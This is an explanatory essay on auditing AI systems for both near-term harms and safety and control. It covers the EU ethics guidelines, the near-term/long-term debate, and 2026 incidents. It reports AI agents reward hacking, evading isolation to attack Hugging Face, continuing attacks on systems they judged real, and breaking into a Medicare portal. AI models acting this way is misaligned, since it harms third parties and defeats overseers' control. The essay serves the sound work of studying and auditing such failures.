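# Auditing AI for Near-Term Harms and for Long-Term Safety and Control

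## What is an AI audit, and which two kinds of concern is it asked to cover?

An AI audit is a systematic and independent process of gathering and judging evidence about an AI system, or the organisation behind it, and reporting the result to those concerned. The practice borrows from financial auditing, in which an accountant checks whether a company's transactions are correct, complete and legal. An AI auditor checks whether a system is technically sound, lawful and consistent with its makers' stated principles. This definition follows *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023), which dates the research field to a 2014 article and notes that an audit can examine a system, an organisation, a process or any combination of these.

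Some laws require AI audits. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires companies that use AI in employment decisions to undergo an independent audit. Technology companies also hire professional services firms to audit their products for risks. Non-profit groups audit companies' systems, often uninvited, to tell the public how those systems behave.

Definitions of an audit also differ, so two people who call for AI audits may want quite different things. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with relevant standards, policies or procedures. Under this definition the auditor needs a rule to check against, whereas the wider definition above leaves room for an auditor who has only a question about what might go wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler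 and colleagues, 2026) gives a third definition, for the most capable general-purpose systems, meaning those no more than a year behind the state of the art. It requires a third party to do the audit, using deep access to non-public information, and to test the developer's safety and security claims as well as its compliance with standards.

### What an audit is not

Developers and researchers check AI systems in many ways that resemble auditing. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" as a general term for two of these activities, evaluation and verification. An evaluation measures or characterises something, such as how often a model writes working code. A verification confirms a specific claim, such as the amount of computing power used in training. An audit usually includes both, but a benchmark score alone is not an audit, because an auditor also examines records and practices and takes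 responsibility for a conclusion that outsiders can rely on.

In a red-team exercise, experts try to make a system fail, for instance by searching for prompts that get a model to give instructions it should refuse. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a week of failed attacks is much weaker evidence that there are none. Outsiders also don't learn from the exercise whether the company fixed what the team found. An auditor can commission a red-team exercise or use its results as one piece of evidence among others.

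Certification is narrower than auditing. *Conformity assessment*, a page from the international standards body ISO, describes it as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. An audit can therefore lead to a certificate, but only if someone has written requirements precise enough for a system to pass or fail. Many audits produce a list of problems instead.

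A developer's staff know the system best and can see all of it, so their own test results are often the most detailed that exist. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on those results alone. Developers have a limited ability to foresee what their systems will do in the world, and they have a commercial interest in the results. Safety teams can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early to meet a launch date. There is some evidence that outside testing helps. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then addressed. These findings don't show how much the testers missed, and the testing fell well short of an audit of the whole company.

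### One model, two uses

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model and sells access to an employer, which uses it to rank job applicants. The company also uses the model internally as an autonomous agent that reads the company's code, writes changes to it, runs programs and has passwords to some of the servers.

The hiring model can fail in familiar ways, such as ranking applicants from one group below equally good applicants from another, or inferring something private about a candidate from an innocent line in a CV. The harm to applicants starts with the first batch of rejections but takes much longer to discover. Each applicant sees only their own rejection, which looks the same whether or not the ranking was fair, so the pattern emerges only when somebody collects the outcomes and compares the groups. If nobody has the duty or the data to do that, the employer can keep using the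 model for years, believing it is fair.

The coding agent can fail in a wider range of ways. The mildest failure is faulty code, which an engineer or an automatic test catches the same afternoon. A more serious one is reward hacking, where a system satisfies the measure of success without doing the task, for example by editing a test so that it passes. More seriously still, the agent might work around its operators' controls by switching off a log, giving itself wider permissions, or copying data to a place where nobody is looking. These failures harm the developer first, then the customers who run its software, and in severe cases people who have never dealt with either. Bengio and colleagues define a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Small failures show up quickly, but if the agent evades monitoring,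 the failure may show up only after the damage has become hard to undo.

The first kind of concern is near-term harm, which AI systems now in use cause or can readily cause, such as discrimination, loss of privacy or false medical advice. The second is safety and control, which covers severe, large-scale harm from more capable systems, through either loss of human control or misuse. Mökander and colleagues find both in the European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* and call them "immediate" and "long-term" concerns, though people dispute whether "long-term" still fits.

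The two kinds of concern overlap. Brundage and colleagues put biased outputs and behaviour that circumvents human oversight into a single risk category, "unintended system behavior", because in both cases the system does something its makers did not want and that could cause large-scale harm. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* instead separates them. The 2025 edition had covered bias and privacy, but Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left the broader concerns to other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel. They did this to divide the work, not because they thought bias had stopped mattering. Still, a reader who relied only on the 2026 edition to learn what auditors should look for would miss bias against job applicants.

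### The distinctions that matter

An internal audit is done by a unit inside the company that reports directly to its board, and an external audit is done by an independent third party. For example, the audit is internal when the developer's audit department checks who approved the agent's passwords, and external when the employer hires an outside firm to test the rankings. Inside a company, "independent" has the weaker meaning of independent from the team that built the system. Internal auditors have more access, but they may go easy on colleagues, and executives can ignore findings that threaten the business. External auditors have more freedom but often too little access. Mökander and colleagues conclude that large language models, the text-producing systems behind modern chatbots, need external audits, but that these audits work only if the developer cooperates, because the developer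 has so much of the relevant expertise.

In a compliance audit, the auditor compares a system or organisation with a fixed standard, for example by checking an employer's selection rates against a legal rule. In a risk audit, she looks for anything that could go wrong, for example by working out the worst an AI agent could do with the passwords it holds. Mökander and colleagues argue that compliance audits alone are unlikely to give adequate assurance for large language models. One of their reasons is that standards for such models had barely begun to appear when they wrote in 2023, and this reason weakens as legislators and standards bodies catch up. Their other reason holds up better, because a model used in hundreds of trades does not fit the rules of any one of them.

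Audits also differ in timing. An auditor might test the model on a thousand invented CVs before release, or study the employer's real decisions afterwards. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before deployment has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The coding agent may also be at work inside the company long before release, or without ever being released, so an audit triggered by release can come after the risky period has begun. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover internal deployment.

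A snapshot audit happens once or at set intervals, like a yearly check of the hiring tool, while a continuous audit follows a system as it runs, like an automatic review of everything the agent does each day. Most AI audits so far have been snapshots. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, the software around it or its users' habits can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors attach conditions to each conclusion and withdraw it when those conditions no longer hold. They would also set the frequency of review by how quickly the thing being audited changes, with periodic deep reviews for slow-moving things such as management and safety culture, and constant automated monitoring for things that change by the hour. A major release or serious incident would prompt an extra review.

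Finally, audits differ in access level, which is how much the auditor may see. The usual terms are black-box access (the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs), gray-box access (she also sees some of what happens in between, such as the model's intermediate reasoning) and white-box access. With white-box access, she sees the model's weights, which are its internal numerical settings, along with its architecture and training data. None of the three levels covers access to people and paperwork, which Brundage and colleagues list separately. The table applies these levels to the two uses.

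| Access | Hiring tool | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | What the seller claims the product does | Whatever the developer chooses to publish about internal use |
| Black-box | Whether a ranking changes when only the applicant's name changes | How the public version writes code, which may differ from the internal version |
| Gray-box | Whether the intermediate reasoning refers to age or origin | Whether the intermediate reasoning refers to tests or to monitoring |
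| White-box | Whether the training data could have taught the model a skewed preference | Whether further training brings out abilities that ordinary prompts miss |
| Records and staff | Who checked the outcomes, and how often | Which permissions the agent held, and which incidents staff logged |

An auditor with black-box access can examine the hiring tool in depth, but she might not learn that the coding agent exists.

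### Two meanings of "generative"

People usually call such a model "generative AI", and the word "generative" has two meanings that matter for auditing in different ways. In the common sense, a generative system is one that can produce content such as text, images, audio or code. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) calls this a functional definition.

The older sense comes from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain and concerns who may build on a technology. *The Generative Internet* (Zittrain, 2006), which discusses personal computers and the network that joins them, defines generativity as a technology's capacity to produce "unprompted change driven by large, varied, and uncoordinated audiences". This capacity depends on how much effort the technology saves, how many tasks it can be adapted to, and how easy it is to master and obtain. *The Generative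 Pattern* (Zittrain, 2008) adds a fifth factor, how easily one person's changes can be passed to others. For example, anyone could write a program for a PC and share it without the manufacturer's permission.

A technology can be generative in Zittrain's sense even if its source code is closed. Microsoft kept the Windows code private, but Zittrain counts Windows as highly generative because outsiders could make a Windows machine do nearly anything by building on top of it. A closed AI model that the public reaches through a paid interface can also qualify, but only up to a point, since the developer can set terms of use and cut a customer off. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues explicitly use "generative" in Zittrain's sense rather than the popular one.

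A PC is generative in Zittrain's sense even if it never composes a sentence, while a greeting-card app that writes verses but lets nobody build on it is generative only in the popular sense. The model in the example is generative in both senses, which makes its effects hard to foresee for two reasons. It can produce a nearly limitless range of outputs, so no tester can read them all. Others can also build on it, so the developer does not know where those outputs will end up. The team that trained the model may never have heard of the employer, and whether its rankings do harm depends on factors outside the model, such as who applies, where the employer draws the cut-off, and whether a person reviews the list. Mökander and colleagues add that performance, though predictable in general, can be unpredictable on a specific task. Zittrain noted early on that single-purpose appliances can be safer,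 since their designers can often anticipate both uses and abuses. A program built only to screen CVs is an appliance in that sense, and an auditor can at least ask whether it screens them fairly.

Auditors need to examine both the model and its applications. Mökander and colleagues reject a choice between the two because some problems, such as the sourcing of training data, arise upstream, and a developer remains responsible for reasonable precautions at the stages it controls. Brundage and colleagues go further and hold that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model or system. The model also needs auditing in the case of the coding agent, where the developer is its own customer and there is no outside application to examine. But upstream audits are not enough on their own. Brundage and colleagues' scheme excludes companies that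 only deploy other people's models, such as the employer, and they accept that high-risk settings need their own assessments.

This raises the question of whether one auditing regime, meaning one set of rules about who must be audited, by whom and against what standards, should cover both concerns. Some proposals split the work into layers (developer, model, application) or grade audits by the confidence they can give, but the hiring tool and the coding agent still call for different evidence and, quite possibly, different auditors. A second question is whether pursuing one concern weakens the other by drawing away attention, money or expertise. A single regime would not settle this, because a legislature could put both concerns into one law and then pay for inspectors who understand only one of them. Two separate regimes could just as well help each other, if one group of auditors gains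 access to training data and company records that the other group also needs.

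## Where did the demand that audits cover both come from?

The demand grew out of two lines of work that came together around 2023. In 2019, a European expert group covered discrimination, privacy, safety and human control in one set of ethics guidelines. Separately, engineers and safety specialists proposed independent audits for automated machines such as self-driving cars, and neither group had chatbots or coding agents in mind.

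The European work began in June 2018, when the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The group was independent and had to write ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment, according to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019). Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, reported in slides for a European Parliament panel that 23 of its 52 members came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. He noted that only four were philosophers (Metzinger, 2019).

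### The draft of December 2018

The European Commission opened the group's first draft to public comment in December 2018. A section of its first chapter, on "critical concerns raised by AI", has five entries. Four deal with uses that already existed or were close: identifying people without their consent, AI that people mistake for a human, official scoring of citizens' moral character, and weapons that choose their own targets. The members prefaced the fifth, "Potential longer-term concerns", with a warning that it was "highly controversial" among them and that they had not agreed how much concern it deserved. A milder warning introduces the whole section, so the members disagreed about present uses too.

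The longer-term entry rests on a simple argument about risk. The members accepted that all AI of the time worked in a single domain and that the scenarios were speculative, perhaps very improbable. But the harm could be very high, so they recommended investing resources in reducing the uncertainty. They gave three examples and explained each in a footnote:

- Conscious AI could suffer, possibly on a large scale, and people might have to grant it rights.
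- Artificial moral agents, meaning systems that form their own moral judgements and act on them, could make it harder to keep responsibility in human hands.
- A general AI that designs its own, more powerful successors might lose alignment with human values, even if its designers had built those values in carefully. Nothing would guarantee that the goals survived each round of redesign.

The self-improving system is the clearest case of what people now call loss of control, but the footnote on consciousness is mostly about harm to the machines. The draft's category of "long-term concerns" was therefore broader and stranger than the "safety and control" that later writers found in the guidelines.

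Auditing comes up a few pages earlier, as part of transparency. The group wanted AI systems to be auditable, which a footnote defines as an IT audit of the algorithm and a procedural audit of the data supply chain. Those audits might show that a hiring tool had learned from skewed data, but they would show little about whether a system's goals could survive self-improvement, and the draft does not include that question in an auditor's work. Human oversight, robustness and safety appear separately, in a list of ten requirements for trustworthy AI of any kind.

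Avin and Belfield did not mention the longer-term entry in *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, though researchers who study catastrophic risk might have been expected to defend it. They wrote from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which reported that its co-founder Jaan Tallinn sat in the expert group. They asked the group to keep robustness and safety as separate requirements and to borrow methods from computer security, including red-team exercises, mathematical proofs that a system works as intended, confidential reporting of weaknesses, and hardware that makes it easier to audit how people use AI. An auditor could have used much of this straight away. They also criticised the "robot apocalypse" story as a poor way to talk about AI.

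### What remained in April 2019

More than 500 comments came in before the group presented the final guidelines on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). In the final version, the members moved the critical concerns from the first chapter to a closing section of examples. They kept the longer-term entry under the same heading but made it much shorter.

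| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Conscious AI, moral agents and self-improving general AI, in the main text | General AI, conscious AI, moral agents, superintelligence and "transformative AI", in a footnote |
| Explanation of the dangers | One footnote for each example | None |
| Size of the risk | Perhaps very improbable, with possibly very high harm | Uncertain, with high impact |
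| Recommendation | Invest resources in reducing the uncertainty | Assess these topics regularly |
| Disagreement | A notice that the members had not agreed | A footnote that some accept the examples and many others find them unrealistic |

The most important loss for auditors is the footnote on self-improving AI. It described a way for control to fail, which a researcher could at least try to turn into a test. The final text only names types of AI. But regular assessment is closer to auditing than a general call for research is, although the group did not propose who should do it.

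The ten requirements also became seven. Robustness and safety became one requirement, against Avin and Belfield's advice, and human oversight moved into a requirement called "human agency and oversight".

### The dispute inside the group

Metzinger's best-known complaint concerned "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining them. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta (*No red lines*) that their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic identification by face recognition, and AI that operates in disguise. Industry representatives then pushed to remove the term from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure it was removed.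 Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. On the day the guidelines were published, DIGITALEUROPE (2019) described them as the result of hard work to find consensus.

Metzinger's examples closely match the first four entries in the December draft, which already listed them under the softer heading "critical concerns". They concerned present or imminent uses. The retreat from red lines therefore weakened the guidelines on near-term harms in the same months that the members cut back the passage on distant harms.

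Klöver and Fanta also reported that the section on long-term risks had "disappeared completely", but the final text keeps the heading, a short paragraph and the footnote. The reporters quote the footnote a few sentences later, though not in its published wording. The difference is probably due to translation, since they wrote the article in German for the news site netzpolitik.org, as *Keine roten Linien*, and the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch published it in English. The English version also gives one sentence from the guidelines twice, worded differently each time.

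Metzinger's own statements vary in the same way. He wrote that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks" in his newspaper article *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, as extracted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. He was more accurate elsewhere in the article, where he wrote that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed". That passage appears in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019), a blog post by a Swedish mathematician who had worked with Metzinger on text that the group did not use. Both men had reason to be disappointed, but the table above supports what they said about the substance. Metzinger also called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject.

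Klöver and Fanta reported that two other members, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw if the longer-term concerns stayed in the document. The claim may be true, but the evidence for it is thin. The reporters had interviewed Metzinger and other members, but they did not identify the source of this claim and printed no response from Dignum or Floridi. Their publisher, AlgorithmWatch, was not neutral either. In its response to the draft, *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*, it had passed on criticism that business interests dominated the group. Dignum and Floridi are both on the final list of members, and the concerns did stay in, much reduced. In *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, Floridi welcomed the guidelines as "a clear benchmark" for judging responsible development.

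There was a reasonable case for cutting the entry. No system in 2019 could do any of the things it described, the draft itself placed them in what seemed "the very distant future", and developers needed guidance they could apply to their existing products. Metzinger agreed that the scenarios were very unlikely, but replied that an unlikely event can still deserve attention if enough is at stake. So the two sides could accept the same probabilities and still disagree about whether a practical handbook should cover the scenarios.

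### Auditing and control in the assessment list

The guidelines bring audits and human control together in a less disputed place, the assessment list at the end of the main text, which contains questions for organisations that develop or use AI. Under accountability, an organisation checks whether its system keeps adequate logs and, if the system affects fundamental rights (including in safety-critical uses), whether outsiders can audit it independently. Under human oversight, the organisation works out how much control people have over the system, who exercises it and when they can step in. It also checks for a stop button or another safe way to abort an operation, and for extra controls if the system learns by itself or acts autonomously. One question covers both audits and control, since it is about measures to enable an audit of how the organisation governs the system's autonomy.

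The questions apply to both uses from the earlier example. An employer's hiring tool affects fundamental rights, so an outsider should be able to audit it. The coding agent acts autonomously, so its developer should be able to stop it and should have additional controls on what it does. Neither demand requires a belief in superintelligence, so by 2019 the group had a practical basis for auditing control that didn't depend on the disputed entry on the distant future.

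It was a weak basis, though. The organisation answers the questions about itself, and it can truthfully report that an independent audit is possible without commissioning one. The guidelines are also voluntary, so a company that ignores them faces no legal penalty. In slides from March 2019, Metzinger also objected that words such as "auditability" and "traceability" covered up an unsolved problem, which was that many AI systems reach their decisions in ways nobody could explain. Even with perfect logs of the hiring tool's decisions about every applicant, an auditor might not know why it made them.

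The Commission moved from ethics towards law with a White Paper on AI in February 2020. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another member of the group, were disappointed by most of it, but in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* they picked out its plan for conformity assessments before sale as the strongest proposal. The EU AI Act later made such assessments compulsory for some systems.

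### Safety audits for automated machines

Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues (2021), in *Governing AI safety through independent audits*, came to the subject from a different direction. They were a team of about twenty from universities, industry and government bodies, and they were concerned with highly automated systems such as self-driving vehicles and medical diagnostic tools. Crashes and other incidents had shown that such systems could fail dangerously. Many organisations had published principles for responsible AI, but the team thought these were often too costly to put into practice and enforce. It proposed independent audits built on three elements, all beginning with A:

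- Assessment: before a system goes into use, someone examines what could go wrong.
- Audit trails: the system records its operation, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure.
- Adherence: the auditor checks the system against the legal requirements of the place where it operates.

The proposal used "safety" in its ordinary engineering sense. A self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian is dangerous even if people can still control it, and an engineer can usually describe in advance what the car is supposed to do. The proposal did not deal with general-purpose models whose abilities surprise the people who trained them. But it gave safety audits a respectable template that did not depend on speculation about superintelligence, and its elements apply fairly well to those models too. A developer can assess a coding agent before giving it passwords, and a record of the agent's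 actions would be among the first things an investigator would want after an incident.

### The 2023 footnote

General-purpose models brought the two lines of work together. In 2021 Bommasani and colleagues, who coined the term "foundation models" for models adaptable to many tasks, wrote that such models "should be subject to rigorous testing and auditing procedures". Mökander and colleagues quoted this in 2023 when they proposed combined audits of developers, models and applications.

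The article's third footnote divides concerns about AI into immediate and long-term ones, the latter meaning safety and control. It is an early and explicit statement that one standard, the European guidelines' demand for legal, ethical and technically robust AI, covers both.

Mökander and colleagues are right in their footnote that the guidelines contain both subjects, but they divide them differently than the guidelines do. The expert group had put safety and human oversight among the requirements for current AI systems. It used "longer-term" for general AI, artificial consciousness and other hypothetical cases, whose inclusion was disputed, though the footnote doesn't mention this. By joining "long-term" to "safety and control", Mökander and colleagues made these cases sound more practical than they were, and made the requirements for current systems sound more distant.

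The wider article also gives less weight to long-term concerns than the footnote suggests. The team adopted a list of six risks from earlier research: discrimination, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious use, harm from overtrusting humanlike systems, and economic and environmental damage. Loss of control is not on the list. The examples of malicious use are scams and large-scale fraud, which are serious but far from catastrophic. An auditor who worked from this list would mainly look for near-term harms.

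Floridi belonged to the expert group that wrote the guidelines, and he co-wrote the 2023 article with three others. If Klöver and Fanta's report is correct, he opposed the longer-term entry in 2019, four years before the article credited the guidelines with covering long-term concerns. The two positions are compatible, since a person can want auditors to examine safety and control while thinking that artificial consciousness has no place in a handbook for developers.

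### The calls of 2023

By then the demand had spread beyond academic articles. Mökander and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who wrote that companies like his should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The institute wanted developers and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

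In May 2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues) reported a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 98 per cent of whom agreed that companies trying to build general AI should have third parties audit their models. The researchers had chosen people who already worked on the subject, so the figure shows how widely the idea had spread among specialists but is weak evidence of wider opinion. Jonas Schuett, who led the survey, was also the second author of the audit proposal with the footnote.

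The calls from this side were mainly about dangerous abilities and loss of control. In July 2023, seven AI companies accepted voluntary commitments at the White House that covered near-term harms as well. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm test whether their models could help with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks, or copy themselves, and whether the models showed bias or discrimination. But testing is less than an audit, and the companies could choose the outside testers themselves.

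## Is the control of AI systems still a long-term concern?

In 2023 Mökander and colleagues called safety and control "long-term" concerns. By December 2026, AI agents that developers were training or testing had broken into other organisations' computers, so keeping such agents within their limits was a present concern. A permanent loss of control was still a forecast. The "long-term" label had caused confusion even before these incidents, because people use "near-term" and "long-term" to answer several different questions at once.

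### Four questions in one distinction

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, compared researchers' definitions of the two terms and found four questions mixed together:

- Capabilities: does the concern arise from current AI systems or from much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does the harm come soon or far in the future?
- Certainty: do people understand the problem well, or is it speculative?
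- Extremity: how large and severe could the harm be?

Each question has a range of answers. The first two concern time but can have different answers, since a system that exists today may have effects that last for generations. The other two concern people's reasons for choosing one problem over another. Even a single author can switch between the questions. In a 2017 career guide, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society was already grappling with, and long-term issues by capability, as those that depend on much more advanced AI.

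This confusion can lead people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume superintelligence was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

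The usual labels also leave out some problems. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether the injustices of current algorithms could have lasting or irreversible effects on inequality, and whether today's data collection is changing what people expect of privacy. These are distant effects of present systems, so neither label fits them. An auditor who takes "near-term" to mean "short-lived" might count the job applicants rejected this year without asking how ten years of such rejections would affect a group.

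The table roughly places four cases on the four dimensions. Someone with a different view of AI progress would change the last row.

| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring | Current systems, often simple ones | Immediate, with possible effects on inequality for decades | Well understood | Moderate for each person, but potentially very many people |
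| A chatbot that encourages self-harm | Current chatbots | Immediate | The danger is clear, but the chatbot's share in a particular death is hard to establish | Fatal for the person, usually one at a time |
| A cyberattack run by AI agents | The most capable systems of 2026 | Immediate | Documented cases exist | Limited so far, but much worse if agents disabled a hospital or a power grid |
| Permanent loss of control | Probably more advanced systems | Unknown | Speculative, with experts divided | The highest, because nobody could undo it |

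The cyberattack does not fit neatly into either group. It resembles biased hiring in the first three columns of the table, but in the fourth column its worst version is closer to the bottom row. The chatbot case is near-term by any ordinary standard, but a death is as irreversible as anything in the table.

The old division does have some basis, because the dimensions are related. People who want to prevent the most extreme harms usually have to accept more speculation, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that this may be a central reason researchers split into two camps. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng's objection was partly practical, since nobody could work productively on the problem before anyone had set foot on the planet. It is a reasonable objection to auditing for failures that no existing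 machine could produce, but it weakens as machines become able to produce them.

Some of the disagreement is about values, and new evidence will not settle it. A person who thinks society should help the worst off first may prioritize addressing discrimination whatever AI agents turn out to do. People with different priorities can still support the same rules. *Bridging the gap* argues for an "incompletely theorized agreement" on AI policy, in which the parties agree on what to do but not on why.

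### How present systems could affect extreme risks

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that it was a mistake to see privacy and algorithmic bias as disconnected from the risks of superhuman AI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, traced some possible connections in detail. They used the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Both extinction and a permanent worldwide dictatorship would do that. An existential risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to it, even if it would not cause one by itself. A common example is a war between great powers.

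On this account, AI systems already in use in 2022 could be risk factors. The recommendation algorithms that social media companies use to hold people's attention can spread false claims and deepen political divisions. In a future pandemic, fewer people might then follow health advice, and a divided legislature might fail to act. AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power. Rivalry between states over AI could draw resources away from addressing other dangers and raise the chance of nuclear war. It could also push developers to cut corners on safety, which would be most dangerous if they still did so when building far more capable systems.

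Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen presented this as a hypothesis. They did not estimate how much any link adds to the risk, and they largely set aside the ways AI could reduce it, so their argument does not establish that AI raises existential risk on balance. It does give a reason to care about some present harms beyond their effects on the people they reach first. But an audit of one system could catch only part of the problem. An auditor with full access to a recommendation algorithm can measure how often it promotes false health claims, but she would not find an arms race there, because an arms race is not a property of any one product.

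Reward hacking links near-term harms to long-term control more directly. In its mild form, such as when a coding agent edits a test so that its code passes, it might waste an engineer's afternoon. In 2026, the same kind of behaviour led to break-ins.

### What developers' agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model OpenAI did not intend to release. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. About 1,200 of them still found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company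 that hosts AI models and datasets.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack gained them nothing because OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to get around.

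OpenAI's technical report dates the start of this behaviour to two months earlier, in May, when agents exchanged their first notes during training. Later that month, an internal team saw some of this activity, including forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders who handled the repair did not know how significant the messages between agents were.

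Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reconstructs the discovery from a conference talk by OpenAI. According to Willison, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned who was behind the attack when Hugging Face said it had already cancelled them. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

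METR's investigation is the best outside evidence about the case, but it had limits. OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, and could remove non-public information from the published version. METR reported that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. It took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. The three investigators spent six days on site and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, so the counts are approximate. They also acknowledged considering whether their report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators.

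OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which a Claude model had gained access to real systems, at three organisations in all. The tests were hacking exercises against invented companies, and the models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment, had left the internet connection open.

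The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 identified a target as real in its written reasoning and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a certain program would be unacceptable on the real internet, but concluded that it was in a simulation and published the program. Fifteen real systems ran the program during the roughly one hour it was available. A third, unreleased model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. This model, the newest of the three, behaved best, but Anthropic warned that three uncontrolled incidents were too few to establish a trend.

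On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, as instructed. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the agency that runs Medicare that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government had released to parliament.

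| | Hugging Face | Three organisations | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the break-in | 11–13 July | April, in the earliest case | 19 June |
| Who found it | Hugging Face | Anthropic, by 24 July | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| When the developer contacted the victim | 20 July | 27 July, though it could reach only two of the three at first | 10 September |
| Longest delay from break-in to contact | 9 days | Three to four months | 83 days |

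The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, so they might never have known without a search of old records. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident four weeks before OpenAI emailed the agency. The email went to an address meant for tips from the public, which agency staff did not check for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email. At an Australian inquiry, OpenAI admitted that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

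OpenAI published six further cases in September under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of these four "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). By 26 September the company had notified more than 100 organisations of what it called "misaligned agent activity" (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*).

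The problem affected more than one developer. METR had recorded 44 cases at the large AI companies in which an agent did something its users did not want, escaped from a test or fabricated its results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These counts probably overlap and mix serious cases with minor ones, so they can't be used to calculate a rate.

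### The case that these were ordinary security failures

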